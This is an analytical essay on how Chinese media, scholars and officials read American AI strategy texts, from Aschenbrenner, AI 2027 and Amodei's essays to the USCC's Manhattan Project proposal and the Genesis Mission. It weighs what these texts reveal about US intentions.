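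In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state which makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance will provoke its rivals to sabotage it. The attacks could range from covert hacking to strikes on data centres. They call this stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They also criticise proposals for a Manhattan Project to build superintelligence, since rivals would see it as a bid for a "strategic monopoly". *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, repeats that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage.

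Their forecast depends on what Chinese leaders believe about American AI. Delaney breaks it into three premises and gives a rough probability for each, on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
- China then takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (60%).
- The United States backs down instead of risking a world war (60%).

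Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. Delaney presents these figures as personal judgements. One reason to doubt the first premise is that scepticism that language models will lead to superintelligence seems more common among influential people in China than in the United States. A Chinese official who shared that scepticism could believe that Aschenbrenner was sincere, and even that Washington might follow his advice, and still see little danger in it.

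Superintelligence Strategy could reassure or alarm an official in Beijing. It shows that well-connected Americans oppose a bid for dominance, but they also expect China to attack American data centres under some conditions and want states to strengthen their armed forces with AI. The paper is therefore weak evidence of the US government's intentions, though it is somewhat better evidence of the fears of some government advisers.

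### A race without a recommendation

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, also used to work at OpenAI. He and his colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They state that *AI 2027* "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that their goal is accurate prediction. They wrote two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which it slows down. In a November 2025 note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

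In the AI 2027 scenario, the Pentagon begins to expand its contracts with OpenBrain, a fictional frontier lab, in late 2026. China steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027, and the president orders cyberattacks in return. By August, defence officials are asking whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. The White House focuses on winning the arms race and has the Pentagon draft a plan for strikes on Chinese data centres. China fears losing and is interested in arms control, but its approaches to American diplomats fail.

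Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the government in the scenario pushes the companies into "more of a defense-contractor-like relationship" but stops short of full nationalisation. Aschenbrenner had also predicted this, though he wanted America to win the race, while *AI 2027* was only meant as a forecast. Both predictions are guesses about how officials would react to events that had not happened, but a foreign reader could easily take them as inside information about a plan because they are so similar and came from former OpenAI staff.

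Some Americans read the scenario as advocacy too. A critic quoted in *se gyges response to ai 2027* argues that people broadly read it as a recommendation and as a cautionary tale about competition with China. The same page quotes an interview in which US Vice-President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper. That remark matters more to a Chinese analyst than most of the scenario does, because Vance can influence policy, but it doesn't show that he agreed with the paper.

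### Sixty-one Chinese sources

The fullest study of how people in China received these texts is *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) by Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical who wrote it as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI. It analyses 61 mainland Chinese sources that discussed the three manifestos or "The Adolescence of Technology", a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Oliver Guest, who co-wrote *Demonstrating Restraint*, suggested and supervised the project.

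| Text | Chinese articles | Share that mention US-China competition | State-affiliated coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | 13 | No separate figure | None |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | 6 | No separate figure | A state-backed think tank |
| *AI 2027* | Over 20 | 60% | *The Paper*, a state media outlet |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Over 20 | 18% | *The Paper* |
| All four | 61 | 43% | |

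Most of the coverage came from technology and finance media. The best articles were by AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), accounts on the messaging service WeChat with millions of followers each. Large finance outlets, including Sina Finance and Wall Street News, covered all four texts. Most of the 61 sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and six had more. Duff estimates total readership at over 1 million for *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. The liveliest discussion was on Zhihu, a question-and-answer website, where threads on *AI 2027* had nearly 200,000 views and those on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000.

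Interest grew over time, which Duff thinks may be partly due to DeepSeek's success in early 2025. But *Superintelligence Strategy* drew the fewest articles, even though it came out after that success.

Duff found that 85% of the sources, about 52 of the 61, took no position on the text they discussed. He describes the overall pattern as serious and sympathetic. Some of the coverage was warm. AI Era, for example, called Amodei "gentle and elegant", although he prominently supports chip export controls against China. But the 85% figure can't establish sympathy, because a technology editor who just wants to publish quickly will also summarise an essay without judging it. It does show that few of these writers treated the texts as hostile propaganda.

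*Situational Awareness* drew a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after it appeared, because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund, so some of his Chinese audience came to know him as an investor. Two months after the essay came out, Kannegieter (2024) had already noted in *AI Timelines and National Security* that Aschenbrenner was raising millions of dollars for a fund based on its thesis. A sceptic could see the fund as a motive to exaggerate, but it also made his optimism about AI more credible than the essay alone did, because he would lose money if he was wrong. High returns suggest that he was right about which companies would gain from AI, but they are not evidence that the Pentagon will take over the labs.

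### Why China disappears from the summaries

All four texts discuss competition between the United States and China at length, but only 43% of the Chinese articles about them, about 26, mentioned it, nearly always in passing. *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* have no separate figures, but the published percentages allow a rough estimate. If each article dealt with one text, about 16 or 17 of the 26 were on *AI 2027* and Amodei's essay. That means nine or ten of the 19 articles on the other two texts mentioned the competition, and about half did not.

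Chinese versions of these texts softened or removed references to China or its ruling party. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation of Amodei's essay replaced "CCP", the Chinese Communist Party, with "large state entities". Wall Street News published a nearly complete translation but dropped the paragraph that singled out the party as a threat. AI Era's timeline of *AI 2027* did not mention China at all. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, an analysis of nine items from April 2025, reproduces the timeline in full. The timeline skips from early 2026 to late 2026, omitting the chapter "China Wakes Up", and has no entry for February 2027, when China steals the American model in the scenario.

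That article first appeared on WeChat less than a day after the scenario came out, then on Sina Finance and finally in *The Paper*. *The Paper* is a state outlet, but it was republishing a technology account's summary, which is very weak evidence of how anyone in government read the scenario.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* favours self-censorship as the explanation for the cuts. Writers leave out material that could get their accounts closed, or worse, without being ordered to. Duff also thinks individual writers and editors probably made the cuts, because the English originals are freely accessible in China and some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly. But he adds that readers of technology media may care more about new technology than about geopolitics. The small number of articles on *Superintelligence Strategy* fits both explanations, since deterrence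 between the two countries is a sensitive subject and holds little interest for people who want to know what AI can do.

Boredom can't explain why a translator would keep a sentence but disguise the party's name, or why an editor would remove one paragraph from a long translation. One blogger, Liu Wei, discussed the race in detail but called China "East Big" (东大), apparently to avoid attention. Another blogger retold the whole scenario, including the parts about Taiwan, in a post titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", which had 24 views two weeks later.

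The reasons for other omissions are less clear. A video account posted only the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the scenario's authors, leaving out the sections on the race with China, misaligned AI, and whether superintelligence could transform science. The last two aren't obviously forbidden subjects, so the uploader may just have wanted a shorter video.

These omissions limit what Chinese readers could infer about American aims. Someone who relied on AI Era would know that former OpenAI staff expected superintelligence in 2027 but not that they expected the Pentagon to plan strikes on China. A military analyst with good English could learn both from the original.

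### Readers who suspected a motive

Commenters on Zhihu were much blunter than the technology press. The thread that *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* describes had more than 36 responses and about 155,000 views within days. Two users, Cui Simo and Zhao Ling, called the scenario "semi-science fiction" and suggested that it might be meant to influence US policy. Another, Hu Yiming, placed it within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI and criticised its hostility to China, especially on semiconductor controls. Users repeatedly complained that *AI 2027* cast China as the villain, and some wanted their own government to take a harder line with the United States.

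None of these three treated the text as a US government statement. They saw it as a private group's attempt to influence the government, which is sensible because it was written to start a public debate. But forum users are anonymous or little known, and an angry comment on Zhihu has no official weight.

### Strategists, soldiers and officials

Few Chinese readers appear to have publicly treated the three manifestos as statements of American policy. Duff reports no examples among the 61 sources. His closest example of an official reader is the state-backed think tank that discussed *Superintelligence Strategy*. He doesn't name it or describe its argument, so it is unclear whether its staff saw Schmidt and Wang as speaking for the government or as private advisers.

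Duff's account includes no such readings, but that is weak evidence about the Chinese government or the PLA. He set out to learn how Chinese media discuss Western work on AI safety, and most of his sample came from technology and finance outlets. It would probably not include an officer's article about nuclear submarines that cited Aschenbrenner in a footnote, or an assessment written for leaders in the restricted internal system. The sample is also a poor guide to how common different readings are, because technology accounts make money by covering famous essays, whereas a military institute has no need to publish its opinion of them.

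Ideas can still pass from these media to officials. Duff cites Matt Sheehan's research on how Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers absorb foreign debates about AI and feed them into regulation. Duff suspects that contributors to AI Era and Synced have some influence on policymakers. If so, the version that reaches officials this way is mostly about losing control of AI and plays down or omits American dominance.

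China's foreign policy specialists have better sources on American intentions than essays. *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution in Washington have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and security since October 2019. The report includes a chapter by Lu Chuanying comparing the American and Chinese paths to AGI and another by Qi Haotian on military uses of AI. Participants in such dialogues can ask well-informed Americans directly whether anyone in Washington is planning what Aschenbrenner predicted.

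A Chinese analyst who wants to argue that the United States is trying to hold China back can also cite US government actions, which need less introduction than Leopold Aschenbrenner. Guancha.cn's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the Fudan University scholar Cai Cuihong, opens with Washington's decision to put the telecoms company Huawei on a trade blacklist. It goes on to the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" policy of tight controls on a few technologies, and to reports that the second Trump administration had considered a ban on Chinese AI models.

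No Chinese government action can be traced to the manifestos. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* proposed in 2025 that censorship might serve as a warning sign. If Beijing came to see the AGI race as a matter of national security, it might block foreign forecasts, restrict what Chinese writers could say about AGI and issue an official line. A year later Duff found that the manifestos were still freely accessible and that there was no coherent state-led narrative about AGI. That suggests the leadership did not consider them dangerous to the public. It may have had no strong view of them, or it may have been content to let Chinese engineers read what their American competitors expected.

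## Essays by Anthropic's chief executive and the company's 2028 paper

Dario Amodei runs one of the companies in the AI race, so Chinese readers have reason both to take his forecasts more seriously than an essayist's and to suspect his motives. Since October 2024 he has published essays urging democracies to stay ahead of China, and in May 2026 his company, Anthropic, made much the same case in a policy paper. In Duff's study of 61 sources, the Chinese articles on one of the essays, mostly in technology and finance media, seldom mentioned US-China rivalry. State media and university researchers were more suspicious in 2026 and generally attributed Anthropic's views to its commercial interests.

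### Military superiority for a coalition of democracies

In the first essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, build powerful AI quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", which he called the stick. The carrot was a share in the benefits of AI for countries that supported the coalition's efforts to promote democracy. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually stop competing and accept the same bargain.

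Amodei called the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Chinese analysts of the Third Offset Strategy had already suspected Washington of wanting to repeat that collapse. Amodei also imagined everyone living under a dictatorship carrying in their pocket an AI version of Srđa Popović, who helped overthrow Serbia's Milošević government. A Communist Party official might find that idea as threatening as the military one.

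Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* he predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get the chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, creating a "bipolar world". He thought China might then pull ahead because it could direct more of its talent and capital to military uses. If China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time, and this "unipolar world" might give them a lasting lead. He wanted tighter export controls to make the unipolar world more likely.

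In a footnote he wrote that he did not want to deny China the benefits of AI in science, medicine and quality of life. "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance," he wrote. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, he gave a second reason for wanting a lead. If the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe, whereas two evenly matched countries would both feel they had to keep going. He doubted that Washington and Beijing could cooperate much on safety but thought they should try.

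*The Adolescence of Technology* followed on 26 January 2026. Amodei gave an American news outlet an advance copy of the 38-page essay, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), so he evidently had American readers in mind. He ranks those he fears might use AI to seize or entrench power. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies such as his own. He denies any animus towards China and thinks its people are the most likely victims of AI-enabled repression. But he compares selling chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and he writes that democracies must "match and outclass" autocracies militarily. He also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. He would forbid governments to use AI for mass surveillance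 or mass propaganda at home.

Anthropic's *2028*, published on 14 May 2026, describes two possible worlds. In the one the company prefers, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and America's "overwhelming AI advantage" deters aggression. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind and China deploys them faster, which shifts the balance of power in its favour. Anthropic warns that a government could field a new military capability within weeks of the model that made it possible. It wants Washington to close loopholes in the chip controls, stop Chinese companies from copying American models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs), and promote exports of American AI. It also expresses respect for the Chinese people and supports safety talks with Chinese experts, but thinks the talks would go best if the United States had a large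 lead.

Amodei's stated aim is to stop authoritarian states from gaining military dominance, but his forecasts imply that the leading democracies would have it instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he compares a fight between a country with powerful AI and one without it to a war between humans and mice, and he doubts that nuclear weapons would reliably protect the weaker side. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, he added that even a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing US Marines of the Second World War. The lead in the 2028 paper is shorter, and Anthropic did not claim that it would leave China defenceless. But a Chinese strategist who believed Amodei's forecasts could accept that his motives were defensive and still have good reason to fear his unipolar world, which is the security dilemma that Jervis described.

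### An engineer's rebuttal

The first Chinese replies came from people in the industry. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* collects reactions to the DeepSeek essay from WeChat groups used by AI engineers, product managers and investors, along with a long rebuttal that one engineer wrote in February 2025. Many in the groups thought Amodei was partly right but had left out inconvenient facts, and found the essay small-minded. One commenter told him that blowing out someone else's candle would not make his own shine brighter. One engineer said that Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI were all calling for restrictions on Chinese AI, and that this was no longer about technology but about "picking sides".

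The engineer who wrote the rebuttal agreed with Amodei that DeepSeek's models were a predictable result of falling costs and good engineering rather than a miracle, but disagreed with him about export controls. The engineer accepted that the controls would make advanced chips harder to get and might delay some breakthroughs, but expected capital markets, supply chains and China's own hardware to defeat the controls in the long run. The engineer thought AI was more like energy or cloud computing than nuclear weapons, and that no country could therefore monopolise it.

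The engineer did not discuss Amodei's footnote on military dominance or his fear that China would be better at military uses of AI. The rebuttal described the bipolar world as one in which America might face a long arms race, although Amodei worried more that China would win it. The engineer treated the essay as a poor forecast about an industry. Only the WeChat commenter who wrote about picking sides came close to asking what the executives' words meant for US policy, and that commenter saw four businessmen taking a political position rather than carrying out a government plan. The rebuttal was widely shared and praised, so its view was probably common among Chinese AI professionals.

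### Three commercial aims

A more official reply to the 2028 paper appeared in English in the newspaper of China's Ministry of Science and Technology. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) ran in print on 30 May under the names of two journalists, Liang and Hu, and on the website in June. They called the paper "inexplicably ill-timed" and more like a public relations or lobbying document than independent research. In their view, Anthropic had three aims:

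- to look technologically superior by portraying Chinese AI as dependent on American chips and on distilling American models;
- to weaken its competitors by getting Washington to restrict them;
- to sell more abroad with the US government's help.

Liang and Hu supported this by pointing to Anthropic's hiring and prices. In March and April 2026 the company had advertised for geopolitical analysts at up to $295,000 a year, one of whom was to brief "government stakeholders". On prices, they cited an analysis by the American company Morph, in which generating 50 million tokens (the pieces of words that models process) cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with comparable OpenAI ones, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. A company with such high prices has a clear interest in keeping cheap Chinese models out of its markets. Liang and Hu advised Anthropic to cut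 its prices and stop writing policy manifestos.

The commercial motive they describe is plausible, but it does not show that Anthropic is wrong about chips or insincere about China. Their account of the 2028 paper has large gaps. They complained that Anthropic had not advocated dialogue but did not mention that it supported safety talks. They also left out the PLA, deterrence and surveillance. Someone who read only the article would think the paper was mostly about market share and who sets the rules for AI. Leaving out the military argument makes it easier to call the paper lobbying and lets the newspaper avoid discussing whether the Chinese government uses AI for repression.

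Liang and Hu saw Anthropic as a technology company "outside its lane" that was trying to influence Washington, so they did not treat its words as evidence of the US government's intentions. Anthropic had interpreted Chinese statements similarly. In the 2028 paper, it noted that claims in China that export controls are futile come mainly from officials and state media, whom it suspected of trying to influence American policymakers.

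### A share sale and the charge of hegemony

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report warning that AI might soon be able to design its own successors. Chinese commentators connected the two events. In a *Global Times* opinion piece, *AI巨头喊“刹车”,小心被算计* (roughly, "Beware when AI giants call for a brake"), Chen (2026) doubted that the timing was a coincidence and accused Western AI companies of using stories about runaway AI to build their brands.

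But Chen also saw a deeper purpose, to block other countries' technology and deprive them of the right to develop. Chen compared this to carbon quotas. Rich countries industrialised first, then capped everyone's emissions, so that countries developing later had to pay. Chen argued that the leading AI companies would likewise limit models and computing power once they were ahead, and everyone else would have to buy their expensive products. Anthropic had asked for less than this. It wanted the world to "have the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, and it thought a pause would work only if labs in several countries stopped together and could verify that the others had stopped.

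Five researchers at an AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai also noted the timing. In *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), they pointed out that the figures Anthropic used to show danger, such as Claude writing over 80% of the company's newly merged code, would also impress investors. They thought a pause led by companies could become a tool of geopolitical competition. They stressed that Anthropic works for American intelligence agencies and that its limits on military use mainly protect Americans.

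Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a WeChat account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, returned to the theme on 30 August. Its article began with Amodei's hope that AI would cure most diseases and end poverty, and linked this to the coming share sale. Anthropic reportedly planned to tell investors that its potential market could exceed $30 trillion. The account then asked how a company convinced that it was saving humanity had come to represent "overreach, surveillance, and hegemony" in people's eyes.

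These writers treated a commercial motive as more than a reason to dismiss Anthropic's words as empty talk. According to Chen, the companies make their money by keeping China behind, so profit and domination are the same plan. This position is coherent but hard to test, because Chinese commentators found selfish motives both in a paper urging America to extend its lead and in a report suggesting that everyone might slow down. A commentator who would have suspected a hostile purpose in either text can learn little from them about what the company wants.

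"Hegemony" can also mislead an English reader. Chen used the word for a few companies' control over technology, rules and prices, which is very different from the military dominance Amodei's essays describe. Tegmark, a Western critic of Amodei, came closer to the military sense when he reported in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that people in American and allied circles privately called the entente strategy "hegemony" or "crush China".

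People outside China were also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", and the Fudan researchers quoted Altman's similar phrase, "fear-based marketing". Chinese commentators could therefore support their case by quoting Anthropic's American rivals, who had their own commercial motives.

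The share sale is a weak explanation for Amodei's views on China. He was already calling for a coalition with military superiority in October 2024, about 20 months before the company filed its papers. A general wish to hold back Chinese competitors fits the dates better. He may also believe what he writes. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares Anthropic's certainty to religious dogma, although he also accuses the company of exploiting a sense of emergency for its own purposes. His main objection to its military argument is that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics, so he doubts that a new model could change the military balance within weeks.

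Another Fudan article, *The IPO Race Among Three AI Giants* (20 May 2026), examines the companies' fundraising rather than their executives' statements. It covers the planned share sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI. The article predicts that the new capital will pay for chips and data centres, and that pressure for quarterly results may push all three companies towards defence work. It also warns that feuds between the founders or a collapse in valuations could give foreign competitors an opening. The prediction about defence work is speculative, but analysts can count data centres more easily than they can judge motives. A successful share sale therefore gives a Chinese analyst better evidence of future American capability than anything in Amodei's essays.

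### Advice that Washington only partly took

Donald Trump was visiting Beijing when Anthropic released the 2028 paper, as Saporiti noted in the Italian newspaper *Il Sole 24 Ore*. His administration was also easing the chip controls that Anthropic wanted to tighten. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, CSET researcher Bresnick (2026) describes a "tech détente" that began after China restricted exports of rare earths, materials needed for many high-technology products. Washington removed controls on Nvidia's H200, an advanced AI chip. Bresnick thinks this was a mistake that will help the PLA.

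Anthropic and the government agreed more on other matters, and Congress was often more willing than the White House to restrict China's access to chips.

| What Anthropic wanted | Where US policy stood in May and June 2026 |
|---|---|
| No advanced chips for China | The administration had freed the H200 for sale |
| Tighter controls on chipmaking equipment | A House committee had advanced the MATCH Act, a bill to align US and allied controls |
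| An end to Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centres | The House had passed a bill by 369 votes to 22, but the Senate had not |
| Action against distillation | A White House memo had accused foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns |
| Promotion of American AI exports | Already the administration's policy |

A Chinese reader who took the 2028 paper as a statement of current US policy would therefore have been wrong about the H200, the most valuable concession on offer, but roughly right about distillation. The paper may be a better guide to later policy. Ding notes that Anthropic employs several former Biden administration officials who shaped AI policy, and a future president might bring some of them back into government.

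Chinese readers noticed the paper's timing. Liang and Hu called it ill-timed, though they did not mention Trump's visit. A May article from the Fudan University centre noted that the paper came out during the meeting between Trump and Xi, and described it alongside the White House memo and the MATCH Act. Grouping the three suggests a common direction in American policy, but it does not amount to accusing the company and the government of coordinating.

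Yao Xu, one of the five researchers who wrote about the pause, and Guo Borui examined the relationship more closely in *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). They discussed *Policy on the AI Exponential*, in which Amodei again called for a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls. The two researchers thought he was trying to reassure investors and repair relations with the Trump administration, which had fallen out with Anthropic over military use of its models. As evidence they pointed to his proposal to ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States. They argued that concern for humanity as a whole would require a ban everywhere.

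The day after the essay appeared, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of the company's staff. Anthropic could not easily separate users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Yao and Guo concluded that siding with the government does not protect a company from it and may harm its business abroad.

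Yao and Guo were therefore describing a company that wanted the government's favour and did not get it. They did not infer that Anthropic was fully independent of the government, or that the two had divided the work, with the White House reassuring Beijing while the company threatened it. Their argument is weaker because they did not mention the easing of chip controls, which Amodei opposed. In January he had mocked the idea that selling chips to China helps America win, and in June he criticised people who treat AI as an ordinary matter of trade. Both are odd things to write if his main purpose was to please the Trump administration.

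Jacobin, an American magazine, went further than the Fudan scholars in treating Anthropic and the US government as allies. *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) argued that the two were less divided than they seemed, since the company had long lobbied for export controls and had wanted Washington to treat trade and industrial policy as national security matters. On this view, the order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied Anthropic's principles to its own products. This explains why the company and the White House often agree about China, but not why the administration allowed sales of the H200 against Amodei's advice.

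### What Beijing did

The Chinese government did act against Anthropic in the summer of 2026, though over a product. Yuyuan Tantian's article says the industry ministry had publicly named Claude Code, the company's programming tool, as a security risk more than a month earlier. The ministry warned that the tool could send information about users' location and identity to remote servers without their consent. The ministry may have been concerned only about data, but Yuyuan Tantian presented the warning as part of a backlash against Anthropic's grand vision. This suggests that at least state-affiliated media were willing to connect the product with the company's ambitions.

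Chinese chip policy is even harder to link to Amodei. By mid-June Beijing had not approved imports of the H200, though Washington was willing to sell it, and had told data centre operators to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers. Amodei's essays would have given an official who read them one more reason to distrust an American supplier. But Bresnick traces China's drive for its own advanced chips to a decision its leaders made over a decade ago, before Anthropic existed.

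## The call for an AGI Manhattan Project and the Genesis Mission

Between 2017 and 2024, the idea that the United States should pursue AGI as it once pursued the atomic bomb went from a company's request for money to a congressional commission's recommendation. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions of dollars from the government to keep pace. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to a *New Yorker* report cited in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted an American project in his essay of June 2024, and the USCC, a congressional commission, recommended one that November. In a presidential order a year later, Trump compared a new science programme, the Genesis Mission, to the Manhattan Project, but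 AGI was no longer the goal.

### A commission that can only advise

Congress set up the USCC in October 2000 to report every year on how trade with China affects national security and to recommend laws and administrative action, according to the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026). The commission belongs to the legislative branch, and its advice has no effect unless Congress or the president acts on it.

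AGI was the subject of its top recommendation in 2024. In the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies*, the commissioners urged Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They proposed two measures in particular:

- Congress would let the executive branch sign contracts lasting several years with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and would provide the money.
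- The secretary of defense would give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that makes suppliers fill defence orders first.

The commissioners warned that China's progress threatened American economic and military leadership, but their recommendation does not specify what the government would do with AGI. A Chinese reader could reasonably take the Pentagon's role as a sign of military purpose. Even so, the recommendation is less aggressive than Aschenbrenner's plan for a lead so large that China could not defend itself.

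Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". On the day the report came out, Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* pointed out that the report's 793 pages contained no evidence for this. The few mentions of AGI were all in passages recommending that America race to build it. The article also listed technical mistakes, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and to OpenAI as a "closed model". The report's definition of AGI was also confused, since it covered systems "as good as" humans but required them to surpass the best human minds at every task. The article compared the report to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles. The Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental missiles, while the United States had dozens.

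The technical mistakes suggest carelessness but don't show that the commissioners were wrong about China. The lack of evidence is more serious, although the chapter documents heavy Chinese spending on AI, including for military use.

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the project, defended it to Axios in February 2025. He had told his colleagues to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence services to warn them. He acknowledged the danger of losing control of AGI but preferred that the American government have it first. Kuiken's argument requires only that China might be racing, so Obsolete's criticism does not refute it. But an official in Beijing could reason the same way about the United States, and with better evidence, since an American commission had publicly called for a race.

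### How Beijing treats the commission

There is little evidence of how Chinese readers took the recommendation itself. Hu Xiaofeng and Rong Ming did not mention it in their *PLA Daily* article on AGI two months later. More is known about Chinese attitudes to the commission. On 19 August 2026 the Chinese news site Guancha.cn reported on the commission's latest study, which argued that China's use of data as a national asset could give it an advantage in AI. The article described the commission as a hawkish body under Congress and accused it of hyping (炒作) the threat. Kuiken, by then vice chair, had led a delegation to China that July, the commission's first in seven years. Afterwards he complained that he had received a cold reception and had not been given meetings he sought. The article called his complaint baffling.

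The same article quoted Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology. He thought Beijing saw the commission as a participant in policymaking, not as a neutral fact-finder, so letting the heads of leading technology companies speak frankly to its members would be risky and bring China little benefit.

If Simon is right, Chinese officials saw the commission as a body that advises the US government and whose advice might become policy, and they kept information from it. The refused meetings support this interpretation, but they are weak evidence of a reaction to the AGI proposal, because the commission has recommended many other measures against China.

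### What the Genesis order kept

On 24 November 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). It describes America as being in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The order put the Department of Energy in charge of a platform linking the government's supercomputers with decades of scientific data. Scientists would use it to train AI models for their fields and to create AI agents to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The department had 60 days to identify at least 20 scientific challenges in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on at least one.

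Trump's advisers could have made the Manhattan Project comparison without the commission, since the Department of Energy and its laboratories grew out of that project, as the order points out. The administration also used more than one precedent. The White House press release, *President Trump Launches the Genesis Mission to Accelerate AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025), called the mission "inspired by the legacy of the Apollo Program", and Energy Secretary Chris Wright mentioned both Apollo and the Manhattan Project in the Department of Energy's announcement.

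| | Commission's proposal | Genesis Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Speed up scientific research; the order never mentions AGI or China |
| Comparison | Manhattan Project | Manhattan Project and Apollo |
| New money | Funding from Congress for several years | None in the order |
| Special powers | Multiyear contracts and a DX rating | Neither |
| Secrecy | Implied by the name but not part of the recommendation | Vetting of users and rules for classified data, but universities take part and the order allows for foreign collaboration |
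| Companies | Paid contractors | Partners that contribute computing power and models |

The largest difference was the Genesis Mission's lack of money. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2025) explain in *The Genesis Mission Executive Order* that a president can't create new funding or legal authority by executive order. Trump signed the order after federal agencies had made deep cuts to research grants, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Launches Apollo-Style Mission to Harness AI and Big Data*.

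A year later Darío Gil, the mission's director, was still asking Congress for money. Both chambers had rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). A Senate committee had proposed capping funding for work related to the mission at about $467.8 million. Companies and other partners had promised $2.5 billion, mostly as computing power and access to models, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion. Gil also denied reports that his office was diverting money from other research, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Clare Zhang, 2026). A foreign analyst looking for a costly signal would therefore find a much smaller one than the comparison with the atomic bomb suggests.

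The official language has since become more dramatic. In October 2026 the Department of Energy presented 18 new grants as advancing "Super Intelligence" in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Its anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), describes the original order as a plan to harness "Super Intelligence (SI)", a term the order does not contain.

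The projects are less dramatic. One will use SI to help design and license nuclear plants, and another will simulate up to a billion electricity grid scenarios in 24 hours. The department appears to use "SI" roughly as other people use "AI". But a Chinese analyst who had read Aschenbrenner and saw only the headlines could easily conclude that Washington had begun the project he predicted.

### Mobilisation, slogan or dependence on companies

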